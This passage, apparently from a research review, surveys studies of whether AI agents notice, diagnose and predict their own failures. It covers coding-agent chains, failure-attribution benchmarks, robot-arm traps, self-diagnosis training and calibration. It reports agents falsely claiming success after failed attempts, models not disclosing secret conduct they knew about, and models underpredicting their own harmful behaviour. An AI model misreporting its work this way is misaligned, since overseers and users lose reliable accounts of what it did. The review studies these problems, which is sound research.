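Coding agents also submit faulty work without any sign that they know it is faulty. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, based on the histories of real open-source projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, could write and run its own tests, and submitted the code when it believed the work was complete. Hidden tests then checked the code, but the agent didn't see the result. The next request built on the code it had submitted.

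On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests, but only 51% of the chains ended with code that passed every hidden test. Much of this drop occurs because the chance of at least one failure grows with each request. If each of 20 requests has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. In the experiment, 39% of chains had no failed requests and no newly broken tests.

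But mistakes also made later work harder. The agents failed a request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it followed an undetected mistake than when they started the same request from the developers' own code. When the earlier code had passed its tests, they failed about as often whether an agent or a person had written it.

The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of submitting a mistake. Asking an agent to review finished code didn't help much either. Ten models each reviewed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and on average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some accepted 77–95% of the incorrect solutions, while stricter ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The test was hard because an agent had already considered each incorrect solution good enough to submit.

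After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent without the message didn't help, so the information seems to have mattered. More than half the mistakes still survived the repair attempt because the agent didn't find their cause.

The experiment probably overstates how poorly the agents recognized their own failures. They had no memory of earlier requests and could not express doubt when submitting work. Another language model wrote the requests, and some were difficult to satisfy from the text alone, so an agent could hardly notice that it had broken a requirement it didn't know about. Between them, two strong models solved only 78% of the requests when starting from the developers' code.

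When agents find problems, they may not act on them. R&D World, a trade publication, quotes a preprint in which agents doing open-ended research used outside tools to help review their own drafts. The reviews raised many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, but the agents struggled to change course. The reviews also never accepted a draft, so the agents couldn't use them to judge when their work was good enough.

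### Telling the two problems apart

To show that a model noticed a failure but didn't report it, researchers need evidence outside the report of what the model knew. Epoch AI had the agents' transcripts. Li and colleagues had written the secret objectives into the instructions. Both studies give good evidence that models didn't report something they knew, although Li and colleagues studied secret conduct rather than failed attempts.

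Showing that a model didn't notice a mistake is harder. The coding agents' poor reviews and their response to the outside message suggest that they missed most of their mistakes. But an agent that vaguely suspected a mistake might also submit its code, then look harder once it learned that the code had failed. A transcript with no sign of doubt doesn't prove that the model missed the mistake, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

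In Countdown, the model that wrote "Yes!" may have misread its own arithmetic, or it may have learned to end answers that way. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when a model doesn't mention an error, their experiments can't show whether it noticed the error.

A more direct test would be to ask a model, in a separate conversation for each attempt, whether its undisclosed failures were correct, mixing in successful attempts so that it couldn't do well by always answering "wrong". If it could pick out the failures, training it to report them would be worth trying, although it may not have noticed those mistakes while working. If it couldn't, more training on admissions would probably produce false admissions as well as true ones, and an outside check such as a compiler or a set of tests would be more useful.

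## Whether agents can find the cause of their own failures

An agent that knows it has failed still has to find out why. Researchers call this failure attribution. A person or a model receives the record of a failed run, including its messages, tool calls and results, and has to identify the decisive step, the one that made the run fail.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, explain why this is hard. An ordinary program throws an exception at the point of failure, but an agent can make a bad decision early, continue without an error message, and give a wrong answer many steps later. This slightly overstates the difference, because an exception marks only where the program detected a problem. The faulty `sumList`, for example, also stopped at a correct line.

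### An early error that the agents got past

The first visible error in a run may have nothing to do with its failure. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, give an example from Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and work with files. The team needed information from a research paper:

1. At step 3, the browsing agent couldn't reliably open the documents it needed. At step 17, it failed to download and search the PDF.
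2. The agent in charge noticed that information was missing and gave the job to the file-reading agent.
3. The file-reading agent downloaded the PDF, but at step 33 it tried to open a file at a path it had made up. The team never recovered.

An earlier benchmark had labelled step 3 as the cause. Barke and colleagues chose step 33 because they look for the earliest failure that the agents don't recover from. A developer who relied on the step 3 label might improve the browsing agent, but the invented path could still make the next run fail if it took the same detour.

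Runs with several errors are common. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, the researchers marked 295 errors, or nearly seven per run.

### What counts as the decisive step

The earlier label came from Who&When, the benchmark that started this line of research. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace the mistake at step *t* with a correct action, and adjust the later steps to fit. Call the result τ<sub>*t*</sub>. Step *t* is decisive if

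*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sub>*t*</sub>) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

By this definition, step 3 is a defensible answer for the Magentic-One run. If the browsing agent had obtained the documents straight away, nobody would have needed the file at the invented path. The two labels differ mainly because one marks the step whose correction would have saved the run, while the other marks the point after which the agents never got back on track.

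Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the final labels don't show their initial uncertainty.

### How often models find it

Zhang and colleagues had language models look for the mistake by reading the records all at once, reading them one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain it. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and only 14.2% for naming the exact step.

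Newer methods do better. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, which learns from failed runs without being told which step caused the failure. SOAP feeds each run to a small open model and takes the numbers inside the model that represent each step. Because most steps in a failed run are ordinary, SOAP can learn from many such runs what ordinary steps look like. It gives a high error score to steps that fit those patterns poorly.

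The trouble is that later steps often look worse than the mistake itself. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to get back from an irrelevant page. SOAP therefore passes some of the blame backwards. The final score of step *i* is

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> + γ*B*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is its own error score and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each one draws on step *i*. SOAP estimates that dependence from the model's attention, which determines how strongly each piece of text affects the processing of later text. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much blame to pass back.

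The table shows how often each method found the exact step that caused a failure in the two parts of Who&When when it wasn't given the correct answer to the task. ErrorProbe uses one model to propose a diagnosis and another to check it.

| Method | Model reading the run | Short runs (at most 10 steps) | Long runs (52 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
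| ErrorProbe | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| ErrorProbe | Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP is clearly better than guessing, which would be right at least 10% of the time on short runs, but it still misses more than half the decisive steps. Passing blame backwards raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on long ones, where one would expect it to matter most. Each test on long runs used only about 29 runs. The method also isn't entirely free of labels, because the researchers used some labelled runs to choose its settings.

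Using a stronger model isn't enough to reliably find the cause of a failure. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, found that models tend to settle early on a plausible cause and leave much of a long record unread. They prompted the models to challenge their answer and look for evidence they hadn't examined. On 50 very long records, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score for naming the type of failure from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking it to reconsider gave 0.479. For GPT-5.5, reconsidering helped just as much as searching. On short records, extra rounds often turned a right answer into a wrong one, because the model had little left to read. In 33 records of web research, even GPT-5.5 with the search prompts located the earliest harmful error only 24% of the time.

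Another approach is to give the model explicit rules, like those a type checker has. AGENTRX generates rules from the tool descriptions, the company's policy if there is one, and the run so far. For example, when an agent reports that a shop offers 11 T-shirts, AGENTRX counts the T-shirts in the tool's reply and compares the numbers. A model is then given a list of the broken rules and chooses the decisive step. On failed customer-service runs from a simulated shop, the list raised GPT-5's accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. On Magentic-One's runs, accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 34.1%.

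A broken rule can also be a symptom of an earlier mistake. In one run, the agent in charge wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and based its plan on that. The list of broken rules drew attention to a safety filter that blocked the agents much later, at step 51, and the model diagnosing the failure incorrectly identified the filter as the cause.

### The same ambiguity as in a type error

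A failed run often has several steps where a different action would have led to success, so the decisive step depends on which alternative counts as correct. Type errors have a similar ambiguity. In `sumList`, changing either `[]` or `+` could satisfy the type checker, so the origin of the error depends on which function the student wanted.

More than one step in a failed run can qualify as the decisive one, so a definition needs a rule for choosing among them. *ReCast* (2026) tests a step by replacing its action with a feasible better one and running the agent again from there. Several steps can pass this test, and the root cause is unique only because the paper takes the earliest. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prefers the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still made the error. These rules serve the same purpose as the weights that Pavlinovic and colleagues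 gave to possible repairs of a type error. They are sensible guesses about responsibility, but the record alone doesn't determine them. *RecordRoute* (2026) allows for this, since its scoring can accept more than one step as correct.

A solver can prove that changing `[]` removes the type error, but to check a correction to an agent's run, someone has to run the agent again, and the new run may differ for reasons unrelated to the correction. Many researchers skip the rerun. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead asks a model whether the correction would have worked, and notes that the labels in Who&When also rely on expert judgement.

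An accuracy of 47.6% may understate how useful the answers are, since correcting one of the "wrong" steps might also have made the run succeed. The experiments on type errors had the same problem.

### Robots and hidden traps

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting the cause of a failure themselves and measuring whether a diagnosis leads to success. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEAF* with agents that control a simulated robot arm. After each command, the agent gets two camera images and the arm's position. It learns whether it has succeeded only when it declares the task finished or runs out of actions.

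Each of the 40 tasks contains at least one trap that defeats the obvious approach. For instance, a key turns only anticlockwise, or a card lies too flat for the gripper to pick up. In the Clear Cover task, the agent must put two red cubes in a red box and two blue cubes in a blue box, but a nearly invisible lid covers the blue box. Repeating the same plan doesn't help, so the agent has to work out what is wrong.

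Across three versions of each task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%. Within three attempts, the rates rose to 87% and 83%. On most tasks, the scene reset after a failure, but the agent kept its memory of what had happened.

To find out what the agents lacked, the researchers took eight tasks with deceptive shapes or hidden physical properties. They restarted each model from its own failed first attempts and allowed one more try, with one of four reports:

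- **Failure only:** the attempt failed.
- **Measured error:** the report adds how far the result was from the goal, such as the distance between an object and its target.
- **Hidden cause:** the report also explains the trap. For Clear Cover, it states that a cube released over the box "stops on the lid at rim height".
- **Repair:** the report also describes a sequence of actions that the researchers had tested in the simulation.

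The researchers ran this twice. The table shows how many of the retries succeeded.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failure only | Measured error | Hidden cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 43% | 53% | 93% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 28% | 25% | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 | 29% | 50% | 71% | 86% |

When given only the cause of its failure, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 of 30 retries, so it could carry out the repair but had lacked the diagnosis. Sonnet 5.5 also lacked the diagnosis, but even when it knew the cause, it failed in about two out of five retries, partly because it is clumsier with the gripper.

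Adding the repair lowered the recovery rate for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. According to Xie and colleagues, these models followed the described actions mechanically and adapted less when an object shifted slightly. That would resemble the literal compliance with tools' error messages that Xu and Wu found. But Opus 5.5 recovered in only three fewer retries and Sonnet 5.5 in one fewer, so the drop could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra, which suffered most from impossible instructions in Xu and Wu's experiment, recovered in four more retries here, where it could follow the instructions.

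The exact percentages are very uncertain because there were eight tasks and at most 18 failed attempts per model. The researchers also built the tasks around causes that are hard to see, which favours reports that state the cause. The results fit the pattern from tool errors and planted code faults, where reports helped most when they contained something the agent couldn't find for itself.

### Anomalies that the agents explained away

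Without knowing the cause, the agents mostly repeated their mistake. Four models made a total of 36 attempts at Clear Cover, and none removed the lid. Agents sometimes repeated a mistake even when the failure was not hard to see. In another task, a card with one weighted end tipped off a shelf when the agent slid the heavy end out first, but GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the same end out again in 10 of 11 retries.

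In 51% of the attempts where these two models missed the cause, they attributed the failure to small slips and adjusted the speed, force or distance of the movement. In another 33%, they treated the odd result as a normal part of the scene.

In one run, Opus 5.5 lowered a cube towards the blue box, aiming for a height of 4.5 cm, but the arm stopped at 6.1 cm. Opus decided that the cube had brushed the front wall, so it moved the cube sideways and tried again. The arm stopped at 6.1 cm again. Opus then concluded that the cube was resting on the floor of the box, and spent its remaining actions on small adjustments.

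A fresh copy of Opus that had information about the lid used the same evidence well. It lowered the empty gripper slowly, found that it stopped at 6.1 cm, pushed the lid off sideways, and put both blue cubes in the box.

On Clear Cover and a similar task, in which a phone has transparent ends that make it too long for the obvious box, agents claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agents mentioned something odd in their written reasoning and then explained it as normal. They had noticed a sign of failure but not realised that they had failed, so training them to be more honest would probably not have been enough. Telling Opus 5.5 to check every goal condition raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause.

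Instructions about how to investigate worked better. Xie and colleagues wrote five general rules for the agent, such as testing its assumptions with small reversible movements and not explaining anomalies away. With these rules, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, and its rate of false success claims fell from 22% to 14%. They wrote the rules after studying failures on the same 40 tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

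The agent's record of earlier attempts matters too. In 57 cases where Opus 5.5 had failed its first attempt at a task whose scene could be reset, the researchers gave it two more attempts with different parts of that record.

| What the agent kept | Recovered, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 |
| Camera images | 22 |
| Images and the robot's replies | 29 |
| Everything, including its own commands and reasoning | 36 |

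Keeping everything was clearly better than keeping nothing or only the images. The last increase, from 29 to 36, wasn't among the differences the researchers found statistically significant, so we can't be sure that the agent's own account of what it did added much to the robot's replies.

### Whether a more detailed diagnosis helps

In LEAF, one sentence about the cause made a large difference. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-MFA*, tested how a more detailed diagnosis affects agents that already have a basic one. They collected 270 failed runs by agents that work from both images and text, either on a computer screen or in a simulated home.

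An agent filling in a reimbursement form misread a grade B as an A at step 26. As a result, it applied an allowance of 100% instead of 80% at step 75 and entered too large an amount at step 83. A coarse diagnosis gives the step and type of the error, in this case a misreading at step 26. A fine diagnosis also includes the evidence, such as the worksheet that shows grade B, and traces the error through steps 75 and 83.

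Human annotators, with some help from models, prepared both kinds of diagnosis. Five models then resumed each task from just before the error.

| Failed runs | Coarse diagnosis | Fine diagnosis | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 30.9% | 31.9% | +1.0 |
| 145 that need images to diagnose | 32.8% | 35.3% | +2.5 |
| 125 that text alone can diagnose | 28.6% | 28.0% | −0.6 |

Overall, the fine diagnosis led to 14 more recoveries in 1,350 attempts, which could be chance. The gain on failures that need images is more plausible, because the evidence there could show the agent something it had misread. On those runs, the evidence without the trace did about as well as the full diagnosis, so tracing the consequences seems to have added nothing. The experiment had no group without a diagnosis, so it can't show how much the coarse version helped.

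About two thirds of the attempts failed despite a correct diagnosis. One agent was told it had picked up a plate when the task was to move a plum, but it moved the plate again and stopped. Another went to the right table and fetched a can, as the diagnosis implied, then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. These tasks can be difficult for reasons the diagnosis doesn't cover, which probably explains why the recovery rates are so much lower than in LEAF.

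Models also had trouble producing such diagnoses. The best setup, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, scored 76 out of 100 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence but only 39 for locating the error. Its account of how the error spread scored 85 for being plausible and supported by the record, but identified few of the steps the annotators had marked (an F1 score of 15 out of 100). A well-supported explanation can still name the wrong cause, so developers can't rely on the quality of its evidence alone.

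### Self-diagnosis as a training signal

Diagnoses that are too unreliable to guide a single repair can still be useful on average over thousands of attempts. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an agent's diagnoses of its own runs to train it.

Their method, FAULT, addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common technique, compares a group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or if they all fail, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments with Countdown. In the FAULT researchers' early runs, 59–64% of groups had one of these uniform results. GRPO also treats every step of an attempt alike, so a sensible step in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the mistake.

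FAULT starts with a model that has learned to write diagnoses by imitating those of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Training then repeats three stages:

1. **Diagnose.** After each attempt, the agent reads its own record and the result. It lists its errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quote for each one. Software discards any error whose quote doesn't appear in that step.
2. **Price.** A statistical model compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. The type of error with the strongest link to failure gets a price of 1. Other types get a lower price, or 0 if they have no such link.
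3. **Redistribute.** Each attempt gets a total penalty, and FAULT divides it among the steps that contain errors.

Suppose an attempt has *T* steps and *n*<sub>*k*</sub> errors of type *k*, each with price *w*<sub>*k*</sub>. Before a final cap, the total penalty is

*P* = λ × min(1, Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*n*<sub>*k*</sub>/*T*),

where λ sets the strength of the penalties. If a 20-step attempt contains an error with price 1 at step 4 and one with price 0.5 at step 9, the sum is 1.5/20 = 0.075. Step 4 gets two thirds of the penalty and step 9 gets one third. The cap ensures that every step of a successful attempt still scores higher than any step of a failed one.

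The penalties are based on each error's association with failure, so an error that tends to accompany failure without causing it also gets penalised. Training doesn't directly reward or penalise the text of the diagnoses, which removes an obvious incentive for the agent to hide its errors.

The researchers tested FAULT on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated online shopping (WebShop) and questions that require a search. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. FAULT, GRPO and GiGPO (a variant of GRPO that compares attempts at similar points) all started from the same model, which had already learned to write diagnoses. SEED also learns from written analyses of past attempts, but had different initial training.

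| Method | Household tasks solved | Shopping score | Exact purchases | Search questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6% | 82.2 | 66.4% | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | 80.6% | 83.5 | 68.0% | 46.5% |
| SEED | 84.3% | 86.2 | 74.2% | 44.4% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 71.5% | 43.8% |

FAULT did best on the household tasks, which allow up to 30 steps, and worst on the search questions, which allow four. This makes sense because the final result of a short attempt already shows roughly where the mistake is.

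The diagnoses behind these gains were often wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers tested the agent's diagnoses on 200 new attempts. The agent placed the most important error within two steps of the right position 48% of the time, short of the researchers' target of 60%. In 31% of cases, it named an error type that wasn't on the fixed list.

The researchers also had another language model judge which step was decisive in 300 failed attempts from training. FAULT had given its largest penalty to that step in 82 of them (27%), while GiGPO had done so in 21. FAULT's penalties were therefore much better aimed than GiGPO's, though its largest penalty usually fell on a different step from the one the judge chose. The judge may also have been wrong in some cases.

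It isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on accurate diagnosis. A version of the agent trained with the penalty spread over every step, instead of the diagnosed ones, solved only 77.6% of the household tasks, but it also differed in other ways. A comparison with penalties on randomly chosen steps would be more informative.

The diagnoses improved somewhat during training. The share of errors outside the fixed list fell from 32% to 16%, and the agent found 71% of the broader error categories that GPT-5.6 Sol identified, up from 66%. The 71% measures agreement with the teacher, whose diagnoses may be wrong.

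## Whether models can state in advance when they will fail

A diagnosis comes too late for a user who has already relied on the wrong answer. A warning before the model attempts the task could prevent this if it identifies which inputs to avoid or change.

### Four ways to warn a reader

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave language models factual questions with and without a necessary piece of information. One asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The incomplete version was "Of which tribe was this chief?", with nothing to identify the chief. A model that guesses Geronimo's tribe, the Apache, could attach any of these warnings (the wording is only an illustration):

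- **Confidence number:** "Apache. I'm 50% confident."
- **Hedge:** "I think it was the Apache."
- **Stated assumption:** "Assuming you mean Geronimo, the Apache."
- **Failure condition:** "I often answer wrongly when a question is about a person and nothing in the conversation identifies them."

A user who sees only the number or the hedge knows to be careful but not what to correct. The assumption gives the user something to correct. So does the failure condition, which also applies to questions nobody has asked yet. Someone with a list of a thousand questions could use the condition to find the ones that need a name added, without running the model on any of them.

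Better confidence numbers wouldn't remove this difference. A model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence are correct. Such a model could give 50% both for the question about the unnamed chief and for a complete question about an obscure drug, but the user has to add a name in the first case and consult a reference book in the second. A model that is right 60% of the time could even be perfectly calibrated by reporting 60% for every answer, which wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

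A failure condition works more like a function's precondition, a requirement that the input has to meet. Binary search, for instance, requires a sorted list. A programmer can check this before calling the function and sort the list if necessary. In a language like Dafny, the verifier can also prove that the function works on every input that meets its precondition. A failure condition offers no such guarantee because it comes from experience with the model, so some inputs that match it will succeed and some that don't will fail.

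### How often models warn users now

Sadi and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 142 questions, each in a complete version and a version with information missing. When information was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest of the time, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

The wording rarely showed which answers were guesses. Across the complete and incomplete versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, at 64.0% compared with 40.2%. But the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

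Models stated assumptions even less often. Of 471 answers to incomplete questions, only 27 (5.7%) named an assumption or mentioned the missing information. The researchers counted these by searching for particular phrases, so they may have missed some. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, which probably discouraged caveats.

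The leading commercial models differ a lot in how often they express doubt when they are wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from three companies on 544 questions that most people find easy, over half of them about images. For each question a model got wrong, another model read one of its wrong answers. It found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found 26%, 10% and 6%, so the order seems reliable but the size of the gap less so. The researchers didn't measure how often the models hedge when they are right, so Anthropic's models may recognise their mistakes more often, or they may just hedge more.

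A model's stated confidence can be uninformative. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small model that Apple makes available to app developers. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, although most of its answers were wrong, and it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Visible features of the answers, such as length, hedging and readability, were hardly any better. The model has only about 3 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger models.

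### Self-descriptions that fit other models just as well

A model needs accurate information about how its behaviour varies between kinds of input to state in advance when it will fail. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge in twelve models, counting three leading ones twice because they were tested both with and without reasoning.

The researchers used nine tests of behaviour, on topics such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy. Each test measures the model in many situations. For example, one test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and each situation is a different academic subject. The researchers asked each model to predict these rates, then calculated the correlation between its predictions and its measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would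 mean no relationship.

A model could make good predictions from general knowledge about AI, so the study needed controls. The researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' predictions about themselves matched what the tested model did, and they gave a model's past results to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4.

| What the predictor saw | The model, about itself | The model, about AI in general | Other models, about themselves | Outside analyst |
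|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| The model's results in other situations | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself never gave the best result. When the models saw the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The 0.35 is an average of several models' answers, and averaging tends to cancel out individual errors. A fairer comparison tests each model's predictions against the behaviour of every model, including its own. The predictions scored 0.27 against the model's own behaviour and 0.25 against that of other models, so the self-descriptions were almost entirely generic.

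The models' low prediction scores can't be explained by all models behaving alike. On tests of whether models break policy, up to 97% of the variation that the researchers could reliably measure was specific to the model. The models' predictions scored only 0.11 and 0.22 on the two versions of this test, although they saw just the opening of a long task. On tests of ability, the model-specific share was only about 4%, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. If models fail in similar places, a description of where AI usually fails could still be a useful warning.

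Asking models about themselves also biased their predictions. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's assurance that "I wouldn't do that" is therefore weak evidence. Leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behavior, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small advantage.

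### The smallest change that would flip an answer

Another test of self-knowledge is to ask a model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models and three yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earn over $50,000. They ran each model on every combination of inputs, so they knew where its answer switched. They then asked the model to alter an input to get the opposite answer, and tried the altered input in a new conversation.

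The alterations usually flipped the answer but were much larger than necessary. When asked to change a house so that it would be worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Such a large change doesn't show whether one more bathroom would have been enough.

When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models changed too little. On the income task, the share of alterations that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 2.9% of the time without this instruction and 14.9% with it. Unstable answers don't seem to explain the failures. In the one model the researchers checked, 91% of the failed alterations also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Newer models may do better, but the more capable models in this group had no clear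 advantage.

Overshooting also happens in ordinary text. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model had to make a negative film review positive with a minimal edit. It replaced "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" with "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Since every judgement in the sentence changed, the edit can't show which one mattered.

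*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) shows why researchers have to use a new conversation when they test a model on a problem it has rewritten. The original answer and the request to change it strongly influence the model's next answer if they are still in the conversation. In one example, a model rewrote a maths problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

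A change that flips a model's answer doesn't necessarily correct it, so these experiments don't directly test whether models can say when they will fail. But a model that can't find where its answer changes will probably struggle to describe the conditions under which it gets answers wrong.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predictions and its actual tendency to agree rose from 0.46 to 0.93 in categories left out of its training. But training also changed how the models behaved, and the improvement didn't reliably extend to other tests.

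A different kind of training, which taught Llama to predict features of its own response to a single prompt, raised its accuracy from 46% to 74%. Its predictions of how often it would behave in a given way across many prompts barely improved, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting a single response is not enough to state a failure condition, because a failure condition describes a whole class of inputs.

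Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, achieved broader transfer with more varied training data. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of many real user prompts. A second model picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
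  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so after multiplication and rounding down, `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs, for example saying it ended at 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 runs had the error. The error also occurred with the names `upper` and `lower`.

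These experiments show that Gemma may misstate a function's range when the parameter names suggest a different one. A programmer can check for this condition by reading the code, and can then rename the parameters.

The researchers turned thousands of such investigations into yes-or-no questions and trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, including transcripts from a different source. They also improved at judging whether a hint in the prompt had affected their answer, which they hadn't been trained to do. On new cases, they predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that only read the transcripts.

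The larger Qwen model still missed most of the hints that had affected it. When a user's stated opinion had swayed its verdict on a personal dispute, it recognised this in 11% of cases after training, up from none.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write explanations of their behaviour, along with edits that would test each explanation. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. This result is discouraging because writing an explanation is much closer to stating a failure condition than answering yes or no is.

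The self-predictions didn't seem to depend on special access to the model's workings. For each of two models, the researchers trained a different model on the same records, and it predicted the original's behaviour as well as the original did. But Li, Guo and others had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a narrower task, so the evidence is mixed. If self-prediction has little or no advantage, a separate model could write the warnings.

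A model whose behaviour changes during training may still describe its old behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a way to reduce this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a cue such as a hint. All the training examples described the original model's behaviour. A penalty kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but some answers still changed. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the original model better.

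The model could also explain behaviour it had learned separately. After the researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations, it predicted with 90.5% accuracy the effect of removing a hint from those questions. But these tasks were narrow, since each model learned about one type of cue, which the researchers identified for it. To state in advance when it will fail, a model must find the cue itself.

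The source of the training examples matters too. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), training a model on explanations of its own predictions usually made its explanations more faithful, while training on the correct answers hardly helped. Li, Phuong and Tan trained models to admit false answers, and this worked better when the training matched the model's apparent beliefs.

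### Predicting failure from outside

Tools outside the model can also predict its failures, often from token probabilities. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Probability spread over many possible next tokens indicates uncertainty about how to continue.

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used these probabilities to predict which pieces of reasoning would end in a wrong answer. For some combinations of model and test, the beginning of the reasoning predicted failure better than the whole text, which suggests that the model had settled early on a wrong approach. For others, the whole text worked best because uncertainty kept building. This pattern held in 20 of 23 combinations, but the researchers used the same difference to sort the combinations into the two groups, which partly explains the high count.

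The method was also much weaker than running the model 15 times and checking whether the answers agreed. On difficult science questions, it scored about 0.42, compared with about 0.78 for repeated runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Pandey and colleagues withheld answers that varied between runs, the rate of confident invented answers fell from 75% to 3%, but fewer questions were answered. This check can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

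Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, predicted a model's failures before it wrote anything. They used the surprisal of each input token, which measures how unexpected the token is and equals −log<sub>2</sub> *p* when the model gives the token probability *p*. On tests of idioms, metaphors and similar expressions, combining several measures based on surprisal detected failures better than simpler scores such as average probability.

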